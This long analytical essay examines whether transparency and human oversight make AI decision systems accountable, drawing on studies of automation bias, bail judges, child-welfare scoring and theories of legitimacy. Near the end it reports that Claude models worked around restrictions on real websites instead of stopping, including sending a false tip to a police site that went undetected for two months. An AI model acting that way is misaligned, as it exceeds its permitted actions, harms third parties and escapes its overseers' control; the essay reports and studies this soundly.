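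Neither philosopher shows how often transparency makes people stop questioning a system, and Klenk says this remains an empirical question. The complaints about SCHUFA's new score suggest that transparency can have the opposite effect, since some people questioned the score's criteria once they could read them. Klenk also finds it hardly conceivable that keeping quiet about an unfair system would be better than being open about it.

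### When disclosure leads to correction

Madalina Busuioc and colleagues offered a broader defence in 2023, arguing that disclosure is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Someone must also question the organisation, judge its answers and be able to impose consequences. If nobody does, they blame the institutions that should have acted, not transparency. Taken too far, this defence would excuse even a useless disclosure law, because someone else could always be blamed. But disclosure was indispensable in New York, where the Comptroller's staff could find the problems that the city had missed only because some employers had posted their audits.

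Busuioc and colleagues also explain why the public need not understand every disclosure. Journalists, campaigners, academics and members of parliament can examine disclosures and raise the alarm for everyone else, but they need original documents and data to do so. If an organisation only explains itself, it chooses what to reveal and how to present it, and outsiders can't check the account. Busuioc and colleagues compare this with the European Central Bank, which responded to demands for openness by arguing that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. They fear that the emphasis on explanation in AI policy will give companies a reason to keep everything else secret.

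Disclosure can lead to corrections when the law gives people a way to act on it, as it does with credit files. In a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers check their credit reports with a researcher's help. About one in four found an error that might affect their score. One in five obtained a correction after disputing an entry, and about one in eight saw their score change. The consumers could recognise mistakes about their own lives, and the agencies had a legal duty to investigate. Fewer people would probably have succeeded without the researchers' help. The corrections changed individual files but not the scoring formulas.

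Publicity can change a system for everyone. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, then published the results and named the companies. The programs misclassified between 21 and 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, but fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Face++ and 17 per cent at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had rates of 31 and 23 per cent.

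The contrast suggests that publicity made a difference, though five companies are too few to prove it. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need the companies to disclose anything, because anyone could submit photographs and check the answers. Researchers can't test a credit agency's score on invented borrowers in the same way, so they depend on the agency or a regulator for the score's error rates.

It can be hard to tell whether a change helped the people affected. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. Applicants there avoided any bias in the tools but were instead assessed by human recruiters, whom the employer didn't have to audit.

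## Can a human overseer correct a system they do not understand?

Suppose a bank's system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 of them wrong. A loan officer reviews every decision. She corrects 40 of the errors, which leaves 60, but she also overrules 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45. The bank ends up with 105 wrong decisions, five more than without her review.

The bank then buys a better system, which gets only 10 decisions wrong. The officer still corrects 40 per cent of the errors, and she now overrules only 2 per cent of the correct decisions. She fixes 4 errors and introduces about 20, which leaves about 26 wrong decisions, compared with 10 if the system had decided alone.

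A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if she fixes more decisions than she spoils. Call the system's error rate e, the share of errors she corrects c, and the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrules f. She helps if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

As a system improves, she has fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to spoil. For an officer who corrects 40 per cent of errors, the limits are:

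| System's errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors she fixes | Share of correct decisions she can overrule before she does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 17.1 per cent |
| 100 | 40 | 4.4 per cent |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 per cent |

The formula counts every error equally. If wrongly refusing a loan does far more harm than wrongly granting one, an officer who rescues good applicants may be worth having even if she raises the total number of errors. The formula also leaves out reasons for human review that don't depend on accuracy, such as giving people a hearing. But regulators usually defend oversight as a way of catching mistakes, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a system but sets no value for c or f. Researchers have tried to measure these values.

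### How often people catch a system's mistakes

Radiologists ought to be good overseers, because they can check an AI system's suggestion against the image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale that guides a patient's further care. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

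When the system's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct in 19.8 per cent of cases, moderately experienced ones in 24.8 per cent and very experienced ones in 45.5 per cent. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have misrated 12 of the 40 images. At these rates, a very experienced radiologist would misrate 11 or 12, and an inexperienced one about 15.

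*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals, because the researchers measured reactions to a simulated system rather than a product in use. A real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably lose its users' trust.

Experience protected people better against AI errors in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of the false-alarm scans as unremarkable without the markings, but only 23 per cent with them. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable with or without the markings.

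An overseer may agree with a system after checking the case again, or just because the system's output reassured them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed a rating, they often said that the system had pointed out something they had missed. When they kept the rating but became more confident in it, the main reason was that they trusted the system more than their own first judgement. A hospital that logged only ratings would not notice this rise in confidence.

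*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how each had performed. Some professionals chose alone. Others had advice from either a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with advice which system they had, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

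The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. Those who chose without a system tended to favour women. The fair system removed that tendency, while the generic system led professionals to discriminate against both women and Italians. Even when a system clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and some of their overrides served their own preferences about gender and nationality. They were paid according to how their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either system throughout.

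This was an online game with small sums at stake, and a real recruiter might fear a discrimination claim. Still, the participants do the kind of work that the AI Act's oversight rules cover. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which is part of the Commission, also concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Does it help to understand the system?

RSNA's press release on the mammogram experiment, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), lists teaching users how a system reaches its conclusions as one possible safeguard. Legislators similarly assume that understanding helps when they require systems to be transparent to their overseers. Carloni argues that an official who doesn't understand a system will defer to it. Experiments have given this idea surprisingly little support.

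*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in all. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula much like the lender's. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some could see the formula.

The apartment-pricing formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the researchers had invented to test whether people would reject the formula's price. People who saw the formula could in principle have worked out what had gone wrong, but their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who didn't see it. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no formula to help them made the most accurate estimates.

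Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the odd layout because the formula gave them too much to read. Their later experiments support this. In one, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier rounds. In another, the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms without a note.

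Perhaps overseers would do better with a reason for each output than with a formula. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people, who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the people, so that each had a fair chance of making up for the other's mistakes. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than people alone or the AI alone.

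Adding an explanation, such as highlighting the words that had influenced the AI, did not significantly improve accuracy further. It made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the losses from bad advice offset the gains from good advice. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

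The same explanation could still help the applicant, who has a motive to look for mistakes. An officer with many files to review may treat a plausible explanation as a reason to move on to the next file.

### When a human reviewer adds something

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using standard deviations to compare results across very different tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence figures from the AI made a significant difference.

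The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust themselves.

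This is a serious problem if oversight is meant to improve accuracy, since organisations often buy a system because it outperforms their staff. But the result depends on the comparison. If the law forbids a bank to let the system decide alone, the realistic alternative may be a loan officer working without it, who will usually do worse than one who has it. The experiments also used AI from 2023 or earlier. In over 95 per cent of them, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three tested a planned division of work between the person and the AI.

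### Judges and child-welfare workers

American judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often receive an algorithm's risk score and recommendation, which they are free to ignore. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

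The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that the judges rejected 12 per cent of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of those to detain high-risk ones. The judges also had information that the algorithm didn't use, including details of the current charges and defendants' mental health, but this didn't guarantee better decisions.

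*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges departed systematically from the algorithm's recommendations in sentencing, which suggested that they had aims other than prediction. A judge who gives a short sentence to a defendant with a high score may know the risk and think a long one undeserved. Someone who measures only reoffending will count that as a mistake. The paper nevertheless found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in imprisonment, the two benefits that risk scores are supposed to bring.

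Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. When someone phones the county to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, a system has given the worker a family risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had put wrong data into some scores, such as a zero where a family had a history with public services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

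Workers noticed something that the score did not reflect, and they acted on it. Among families shown with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, but only about 30 per cent of the rest. Of the families investigated, the county opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low, against 15 per cent of the others in that range.

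They resisted less well when scores were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the families the system flagged for mandatory investigation and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake, compared with 45 per cent of all reports. Some of the families flagged by mistake may have been at fairly high risk anyway, and De-Arteaga and colleagues had no perfect measure of the truth, only the score the system should have displayed.

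The difference between the judges and the call workers probably has a lot to do with the kind of mistake they faced. A call worker could find the history that the score had left out in the county's records, but a judge cannot check a forecast against events that haven't happened yet. For the same reason, a loan officer is more likely to notice that a system has confused two borrowers than that it has misjudged a borrower whose data are correct.

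### What an overseer needs

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the call workers succeeded partly because they still had the phone call, the original records and time to look at them. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score. Nobody knows whether staff who have always had a score would do as well, so an organisation that relies on oversight may need to keep giving people practice without the system.

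The apartment experiment suggests that independent information helps most if the overseer uses it before seeing the system's answer. A bank could hide the score until the officer had read the file and recorded her own view, but this would remove much of the time saving that led the bank to buy the system. At ten minutes per file, reviewing 1,000 files would take her about 167 hours, or just over four weeks of full-time work.

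Organisations that don't pay for that time may get a review in name only. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that people rely more on a system when they are under time pressure or the task is complex. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes contractors who graded the answers of OpenAI's models for the company. Several lost the work because they had used AI to do it. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a resource that can run out, which would be a reason to save it for the cases that need it most.

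The overseer also needs the authority to disagree. Allegheny's workers had it, and they declined to investigate about a third of the flagged families even though this required a supervisor's approval. McClune argues that workplaces tend to penalise the person who overrides the system. Her article is an opinion piece, not a study, but a bank that counts how many files each officer clears in a day gives its officers an obvious incentive not to override.

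The authority to override a system is not much use without feedback on how decisions turn out. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well, and they wanted guidance on when to override it. A judge who detains someone can't find out whether that person would have returned for trial. Practice alone doesn't seem to teach people when to override a system. In an experiment described in a Parliament Magazine article, people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

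An organisation could create some of the missing feedback by slipping files with known errors into the officer's queue, much as airports insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check. It would then learn her values of c and f, and she would learn which errors she tends to miss.

Public pressure is a poor substitute for understanding the system. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial barely changed. The judges had become more cautious but no better at telling which recommendations were wrong.

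None of this requires the overseer to understand how the system works internally. The Allegheny score came with no explanation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that displaying the system's inputs might have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from checking the original records. Wood and Rebera argue that people with well-trained judgement and a minimum of knowledge about what a system does can use an opaque system responsibly. The evidence supports them where the overseer can examine the case for herself. Otherwise, she lacks the information to judge it, and Carloni is right to fear that she will simply defer to the system.

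### Who should have to prove that oversight works?

Legislators have seldom asked for evidence of any of this. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Seven go further and ask for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely.

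Green identifies three conditions in those seven documents. The overseer must be able to overrule the system, must understand it, and must weigh other relevant information instead of relying on the system. California's definition of human involvement contains almost the same conditions. Green objects that people who are free to overrule algorithms often do so badly, that explanations don't reliably help them, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the output.

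Green also finds a contradiction in the Loomis judgment. Wisconsin's supreme court accepted the use of COMPAS partly because the sentencing judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green argues that a court has no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. A score meant to improve sentencing must change some sentences, so the court has to ask whether it is good enough to do that.

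Green concludes that oversight rules give people a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. He would require government agencies to prove, before using an algorithm for important decisions, that their proposed form of oversight works and to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable. They would test the oversight first on ordinary people and then on the staff who would use the algorithm, and keep monitoring when staff override it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

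His summary of the evidence is somewhat too bleak. He mentions the Allegheny study but treats it as an exception, without asking what the county did differently. A laboratory test would not settle everything either, because people may handle an invented report of child abuse differently from a real one. These are reasons to test oversight where people will use it. Only the agency has the staff, cases and records to do that, so it seems fair to ask it for the evidence. The article in The Parliament Magazine similarly called for the AI Act to make tests of human oversight compulsory.

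Green's proposal covers government agencies, so it would not apply to a private bank. Evidence of good oversight also would not answer objections to a system's purpose. Green accepts that even ideal overseers could make an unjust system harder to oppose, because its defenders could point to how well the overseers were doing.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it, by taking the blame for events they may have had little control over.

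Green's main example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers for an improper investigation. So did the police chief, who said that facial recognition had not failed and that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen to give him a system with that error rate.

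The prospect of blame also affects how people oversee. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can point to it if the defendant reoffends, and so risks less blame than one who overrides it. If Albright is right, overseers have a reason to agree with the system whether or not they believe it.

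This doesn't fully match what happened in Detroit, where officers were punished for following the system. The difference may be that a judge's superiors had endorsed relying on the score, whereas Detroit's leaders could say that the officers should have done more. An overseer can't always know in advance whether her superiors will back her for relying on the system.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". It comes from engineering, where a controller receives signals from sensors and sends instructions back to a machine, and a person can be part of that circuit. A system that recommends refusing a loan has no such circuit, so the public cannot learn from the phrase what the reviewer sees, when she can intervene or whether she ever changes anything. They call using the phrase to make a product look safe "humanwashing", by analogy with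 greenwashing. They would ask anyone who uses the phrase what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

That is a good question to put to a bank. But Wilson and colleagues go too far when they infer from the work of Vaccaro and colleagues that better AI may lead to worse outcomes. That analysis measures losses relative to the AI working alone. A person reviewing an excellent system may make more mistakes than the system would alone, but still fewer than she would make with a mediocre one.

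### Systems that outpace their overseers

In some fields, human overseers are now far less accurate than the systems they would oversee. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports a study in which an AI system and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

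Suppose such a physician reviews the system's answers to 1,000 of the hard cases, of which 830 are correct and 170 are wrong. If she replaces its diagnosis with her own whenever they differ, she will be right 36 per cent of the time, the same as without the system. To improve on the system, she must recognise which answers are wrong. Even if she corrected 36 per cent of the wrong answers, or about 61, she would cancel that gain by spoiling about 7 per cent of the correct ones. Her chances are better in a real clinic, where she can examine the patient and notice things that nobody typed into the system. The study compared physicians with the system and includes no figures for physicians reviewing its answers.

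Utah is trying a different arrangement for a system that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which software from Nolla Health chooses from a short list of creams and other topical products. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and from then on review only a weekly sample.

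The physician's role thus changes from correcting individual prescriptions to measuring how often the system errs. If she finds no errors in 100 independent cases, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 cases without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Both figures assume that she recognises every error she sees. Those 500 cases would probably not reveal a harmful reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. This uncertainty may be tolerable for acne creams, which a patient can stop using, but the results would be a weak basis for loosening oversight of a drug that can kill.

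Some systems act before anyone reviews them. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. But according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and other press reports, the company took two months to detect the incident and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

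Few organisations know more about a model than the company that trained it, and Anthropic had the power to stop this one, but neither helped while nobody was checking what the model had done. One answer is to have another machine monitor the model, since it doesn't tire or lose concentration. Wood and Rebera accept this in some cases, though they warn that a machine can miss things a person would recognise as important. The same arithmetic also applies to an automated monitor as to the loan officer, because every false alarm stops legitimate work or takes up the time of whoever has to check it.

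Anthropic's immediate response was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so that a model that misbehaved during a test could no longer reach a real website, even if no one noticed in time.

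## Do the two principles miss a deeper problem of coercion?

Better explanations and overseers would improve how organisations use AI systems on people, but some critics think regulators should first ask whether an organisation may use a given system on people at all. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) calls this the question of legitimacy and puts it before questions of fairness, which concern how someone exercises power over others. It warns that people who discuss fairness first tacitly accept the decision-maker's power.

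A loan applicant might have no complaint about the explanation she received or the officer who reviewed her file, and still object that she had no choice about the scoring. Critics often call this coercion. Their objection has four steps:

1. Someone coerces a person by making her do or accept something when she has no acceptable alternative.
2. Organisations use AI systems to decide about things that people can't do without, such as benefits, jobs and credit, and anyone who refuses the system loses the chance of getting them.
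3. An explanation doesn't give such a person an alternative, and neither does an official who reviews the system's output.
4. Organisations can therefore coerce people with AI systems while complying fully with both principles.

### A claimant who cannot refuse

Suppose a disabled woman lives on a benefit of 1,100 euros a month. The agency that pays it introduces a system that estimates how much support each person needs, and its estimate for her is 900 euros. The agency tells her the criteria, their weights and the facts that lowered her estimate. An official with the training, time and authority to change the estimate meets her, reads her medical file and agrees with it. If she refuses the assessment, the agency will stop paying her altogether.

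The claimant has received everything the two principles could give her, and she still can't refuse, so the third step seems to hold in her case. But she would have had no more choice if the official had calculated the 900 euros by hand. She has to accept an assessment because the law makes the benefit depend on one, and welfare laws did that long before agencies used AI.

The argument also doesn't show that anyone has wronged her. States force people to pay taxes and stop at red lights, and most people think this is justified if the state has good reasons and follows proper procedures. A critic of AI has to explain why the coercion is unjustified in this case and what the system contributes to it.

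The second step raises a different difficulty, because it treats benefits and loans alike. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers. A threat would make a person worse off than she would be in the normal or morally expected course of events, and an offer would not. The claimant has a legal right to support, so the agency threatens her when it says it will stop her payments. A bank that lends only to people who accept a credit check makes them an offer, since nobody has a general right to a loan. The bank therefore doesn't coerce an applicant under Nozick's test, however badly she needs the money, but it does under the definition in the first step, which depends only on her alternatives.

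Critics of AI use "coercion" loosely. Some mean the state's power to make people obey, and ask whether the state can still justify it. Others mean domination by a company that people depend on. Still others mean influence that people hardly notice on their own thinking. Someone could accept one of these complaints and reject the rest.

### Public power without acceptable reasons

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher assumed that public decisions are coercive and asked what makes them legitimate. He used "algocracy" to mean a form of government in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and so limit what the people involved can do. He focused on decisions that nobody affected by them can follow, and set aside the worry about governments secretly collecting data, which concerns privacy.

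His model was David Estlund's argument about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If good results make a government legitimate, and some people are better than others at achieving them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resisted this conclusion because a government must justify its power with reasons that the people under it can understand and accept. Danaher thought the same problem would arise if governments deferred to software for its speed and accuracy. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

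- Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
- Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
- This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrated the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Some used an algorithm that assigned each item to wherever there was shelf space, so very different products ended up side by side. The workers knew this saved space and time, but they couldn't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher feared that officials and citizens would end up in the same position.

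He thought it would not be enough for people to know a system's general purpose, for example that a tax authority's software picks out likely evaders. A state that respects its citizens as equals must let them examine and criticise the factors behind its decisions, though they needn't understand every technical detail.

Danaher wasn't satisfied with human review either. A reviewer can't check a system that nobody understands. If experts do understand it, citizens and courts have to take the experts' word for how it works, which replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts. Danaher admitted that people already depend on experts in much of public life, but he saw this as a compromise worth escaping, and he expected data mining to widen the gap between experts and the public.

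Because these systems can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, he didn't conclude that governments should dismantle them. He expected governments to get better results and sometimes fairer procedures, but with less human understanding and control.

This objection to the two principles is weaker than it first appears. Danaher wants people to understand public decisions and take part in them, which is close to what transparency and human control are for. He objects that governments may be unable to provide either. The claimant understands how the agency reached 900 euros, and she has put her case to someone who could change the figure. On Danaher's account, she lacks only a say, beyond her vote, in choosing the criteria.

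His critics have attacked both premises. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* answers the second by pointing out that many decision systems use readable methods such as decision trees, and that techniques exist for explaining the others. Rudin's readable credit model supports this reply, at least for decisions based on facts in a table. The reply is weaker when systems are kept secret, or when each system in a chain uses the outputs of the one before.

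Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations. If an official hides her reasons, for example, a claimant may be unable to appeal. But an algorithmic decision-maker doesn't seem to have obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that standards developed for human government don't apply to algorithms with quite the same force, and that critics need new grounds for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate.

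The first part of this reply is convincing. Hardly anyone would object if a benefits agency sorted its post with software that nobody understood, because no one's rights would depend on it. The second part matters most for an imagined government in which an algorithm itself rules. In the claimant's case, a public agency made the decision, and it owes her reasons and a hearing whatever tools it used. Italy's Council of State took a similar view of the education ministry's software.

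Defenders of Danaher's first premise can also appeal to the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary. According to MINT Research's summary of his *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, opaque systems may make this impossible. Lazar's requirement concerns the public as a whole, so an agency wouldn't satisfy it by explaining each decision privately to the person affected.

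### Who writes the rule

Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, is wary of the word "algocracy" because it suggests that algorithms hold the power. In her account, power lies with the people who design the systems, or rather with those who pay them. Under the rule of law, legal limits bind the government too, whereas under rule by law the government uses law to control others. Smuha fears that public authorities will move from the rule of law to rule by law, deliberately or not, as they turn legal rules into code.

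She gives the example of a Belgian law that lets migrants in Belgium apply for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. The legislature left the phrase open so that officials could respond to situations it hadn't foreseen. If the authorities automated the rule, programmers would have to decide in advance which circumstances count and which data would prove them. An official using the system might never learn that the programmers had made these choices, and a migrant's application would fail if they hadn't considered that migrant's situation.

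Smuha identifies five connected dangers in such systems. Efficiency takes priority over justice, and programmers with no training in public decision-making settle what the law means. The coded rule is too rigid for unusual cases. Courts and parliaments struggle to hold anyone responsible for choices they can't see. Finally, a later government can use the same infrastructure for another purpose. After the 2016 terror attacks, Belgium installed cameras that read number plates, to catch terrorists and other criminals. It later also used them to find the cars of people who owed money to the finance ministry.

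She doubts that letting an official make the final decision would help much, because heavy caseloads, performance targets and ignorance of how the system works leave officials little room for judgement. The claimant's official doesn't have these problems, so that part of the criticism doesn't apply in this case. But the official's competence doesn't affect who chose the weights, or whether a new minister could have them changed overnight.

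In *Rule by Automation* (2022), Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that governments can make people freer and more equal by using automated systems that remove the need for officials' discretion. If a claimant's income depends on a caseworker's judgement, she has to stay on good terms with him, and he may give her less than her neighbour because he dislikes her. If software applies one rule to everyone, she doesn't need his goodwill. Sparks and Jayaram think this realises the rule of law more fully. They acknowledge a rival view that freedom and equality depend on a valuable relationship with the people in power, and that view may give governments a reason to keep some human discretion.

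Danaher discusses a similar argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who thinks automation can protect minorities from officials' prejudices. Zarsky suggests that a privileged majority may prefer human officials because it expects them to be biased in its favour. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, since programmers can build the same biases into software, but he thinks careful designers might reduce them.

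Smuha accepts that automation can deter corrupt or illegal behaviour by officials. But it only stops them from departing from the coded rule, which may itself be arbitrary or unlawful. She argues that officials' discretion passes to programmers whom claimants will never meet.

Sparks and Jayaram have the stronger argument when the rule is fixed and public and people can check how officials apply it. SCHUFA's twelve criteria come fairly close to meeting these conditions, although SCHUFA is a private company. When the rule is secret or keeps changing, a claimant can't tell whether the system has freed her from somebody's arbitrary will or only hidden it from her. Their case for automation therefore depends on transparency. It also counts against human control, because an official who can make an exception for one claimant can refuse to make it for another.

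### Private power and the chance to leave

Isaiah Berlin, whose account of freedom has shaped most later discussion, associated the modern idea of freedom with being able to "act unobstructed by others". *Digital Domination* (2025) describes how a rival account, republican liberty, developed in response to Berlin. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, uses the example of a slave with a kindly master. The master never interferes, so the slave seems free on Berlin's definition. Pettit says the slave is not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

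Jonne Maas applied this idea to AI in *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022). She argued that people subject to a system depend on its developers and on the organisations that use it, because they need the system to reach their own goals. For example, a borrower needs a good score to get a mortgage, but the credit agency doesn't need that particular borrower. If nobody can hold the powerful side to account, the dependence becomes domination, even if the system treats everyone well. In *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), Maas made non-domination an aim of design.

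Researchers have applied the same idea to employment. James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad argued in *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy* (2022) that some algorithms help the owners and managers of ride-hailing and delivery companies dominate workers. In their account, the algorithm supports a relationship between people and doesn't dominate anyone itself. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark described such a relationship in a 2016 study of Uber drivers, who had to accept rides without knowing the destination or whether the fare would be worthwhile. Drivers who refused or cancelled too many rides risked losing access to the app.

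Uber has since begun to show many drivers the fare and destination before they accept. This makes the app more transparent and lets drivers avoid rides that would lose them money. But Uber chose to make the change and can reverse it unless a law or contract prevents it. A driver who understands all the app's current rules may therefore still have no protection against new ones.

A more basic weakness of human control as a remedy for domination is that the overseer works for the organisation that holds the power. A fair and competent manager who reviews a driver's suspension resembles Pettit's kindly master, unless the driver can appeal to someone the company doesn't employ. Better oversight may improve the company's decisions and still leave the driver just as dependent on its goodwill.

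The obvious reply is that drivers can leave. Robert Taylor argued in *Exit Left* (2017) that republicans should pay more attention to this possibility, because competition limits what a boss can do to his workers. If enough workers would go to a rival when a company treats them badly, the company has a reason to treat all of them well, including those who would stay.

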